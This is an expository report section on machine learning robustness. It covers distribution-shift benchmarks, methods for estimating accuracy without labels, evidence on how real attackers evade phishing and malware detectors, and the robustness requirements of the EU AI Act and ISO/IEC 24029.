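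Training methods designed for robustness were no more dependable. Koh and colleagues tried three and found a clear improvement only in detecting toxic comments. There, a method that focuses on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. None of the three beat standard training at the new hospital. On the camera-trap images, IRM, which is designed to find patterns that hold in every training environment, lowered the score from 31.0 to 15.1. Koh and colleagues also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image benchmark but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

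### Estimating accuracy without labels

A model's owner usually has plenty of images from the new setting but no labels for them, so several methods estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest, which uses the model's average confidence as the estimate. This works if the model is well calibrated in the new setting, but models are often too confident after a shift.

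Average thresholded confidence (ATC) corrects for this with labelled data from the old setting. Suppose a model is right on 90% of those images, and its confidence exceeds 0.62 on 90% of them. ATC then uses 0.62 as its threshold, and if the model's confidence exceeds 0.62 on 78% of images in the new setting, ATC estimates its accuracy there as 78%. Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the labels the model predicts in the new setting with the true labels in the old one, and uses the mismatch as its estimate of the error. The agreement method, seen earlier in the tests of attacked images, uses how often pairs of models give the same answer.

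Liu and colleagues found that estimates from average confidence were off by 4.8 points on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, while those from ATC were off by 1.3. On product reviews with a different mix of groups, ATC was the less accurate of the two, with an error of 5.8 points against 4.2. Their method, which learns which patterns in the logits usually accompany correct answers, reduced the error on the reviews to 1.2 points. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, it was less accurate than ATC (4.2 points against 2.3).

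If the aim is only to choose a model, an estimate has to put the models in the right order. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods in this way on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They count a method as effective on a dataset if its rank correlation with true accuracy exceeds 0.7. That is a fairly low bar. For normally distributed results, a correlation of 0.7 means that about a quarter of pairs are in the wrong order. The table shows three of the methods on eight datasets:

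| Dataset | Shift | ATC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collected images | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 5 |
| CINIC-10 | Images from another source | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 4 |
| FMoW | Satellite images, new years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 4 |
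| iWildCam | New wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

Nine of the ten methods were effective on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Between one and four were effective on each of the five datasets that Yu and colleagues discuss as shifts in data collection, which include CINIC-10. But methods did not always do better on corruptions than on natural shifts. Only two were effective on a smaller version of ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted images, while nine were effective on a natural shift consisting of photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds.

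Ordinary accuracy already predicts accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, so the high correlations there are less useful than they look. An unlabelled estimate is most valuable where ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor, as it is for the new hospital in Camelyon17. There the agreement method tended to rank the worse models higher. COT did well, but an owner without labels couldn't have known which method to trust.

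COT's worst results, such as its correlation of −0.92 on CelebA, probably come from a change in the mix of labels. In CelebA, models decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. The shifted test set contains only blond men, so a perfect model would answer "blond" every time. The original data has mixed labels, and COT counts the difference as error. The same problem could arise at a clinic if a larger share of its patients are ill than at the hospital that supplied the training data. Yu and colleagues suggest that failures on datasets of this kind also occur because models can be very confident when they rely on a misleading feature such as sex.

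Methods that use only inputs can't detect some shifts. In the earlier lending example, the detailed model became much less accurate when group 2 began to repay, but the applications stayed the same. The model's predictions and confidence didn't change, so all of these methods would have given the same estimate before and after.

Labelling a small random sample avoids that problem. With 200 labelled images and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate has a typical error of about 2.3 points and a 95% margin of 5.5 points, whatever the kind of shift. An expert might label 200 tissue images in a few days. A lender, however, may have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and estimates made without labels could at least give a warning in the meantime.

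### What real attackers do

A score for attack resistance predicts reliability only if real attackers resemble the simulated ones. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses a neural network to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. They have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages on the website for *Real Attackers Don't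 Compute Gradients*.

This evidence has gaps, and the researchers say they can't yet prove the claim in their title. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so the experts would not have seen any gradient-based attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

A 2021 competition suggests why simple methods appeal to attackers. Contestants edited phishing pages to get past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of web pages. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the query count is a poor measure of total effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and found only three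 that gave a cost in money and none that counted human work.

A classifier is also usually only one part of a defence. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones try to stop attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts. Few events reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. If the earlier layers stop 90% of attempts and an attack fools the last classifier 95% of the time, the classifier's robust accuracy is 5%, but only 9.5% of attempts get through the whole system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise note that researchers often study models in isolation, while in practice models are part of larger systems.

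Newer work supports the same conclusion, though little of it observes attackers directly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that an attacker on a computer network has no access to the detector's gradients and usually can't query it, so blind changes to the traffic are more practical. *TraceScope* (2026), which presents a tool for checking suspicious web addresses, describes attackers who avoid detectors that look for company logos by using a generic "security update" page with no logo. Existing detectors caught roughly 0% to 12% of such pages, and the new tool caught 56%. Other attackers put their forms on Google's own service so that the address looks trustworthy.

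Removing a logo from a phishing page is a large change in any ℓp norm, but the attack can still work because the page only has to convince its victims, not resemble an earlier version of itself. A score based on small perturbations therefore gives little information about this threat. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike the training data, so accuracy on newly collected phishing pages would probably be a better guide, even though researchers usually classify that as a test of distribution shift.

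Small perturbations still matter when an attacker has to preserve the original content, for example to get a banned photograph past a filter. Such attacks don't require gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the most successful ones, much as Square Attack does with images. Attackers may also turn to more elaborate methods once defenders have blocked the easier ones. A low robust accuracy is therefore a reason to look for other protection, but it doesn't predict how often attacks on the deployed system will succeed.

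### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The article covers errors and faults separately from attacks, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Providers must state their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum value, perturbation budget or combined robustness score.

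Article 9 still requires providers to define their own metrics and thresholds, suited to the system's purpose, before testing against them. A maker of eye-disease software could therefore set one threshold for new cameras and another for blurred photographs. Article 72 also requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale, which are needed to compare a score with performance in the field.

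These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. Providers who follow these European technical standards are legally presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, including one on robustness. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and had still not finished when the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025.

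Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard on the robustness of neural networks, is a 2021 technical report that offers a choice of statistical methods, formal proofs and empirical methods such as field trials. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove properties such as stability, meaning that the output stays the same or nearly the same across a defined range of inputs. The user has to choose the property and the range, and neither part prescribes a single score.
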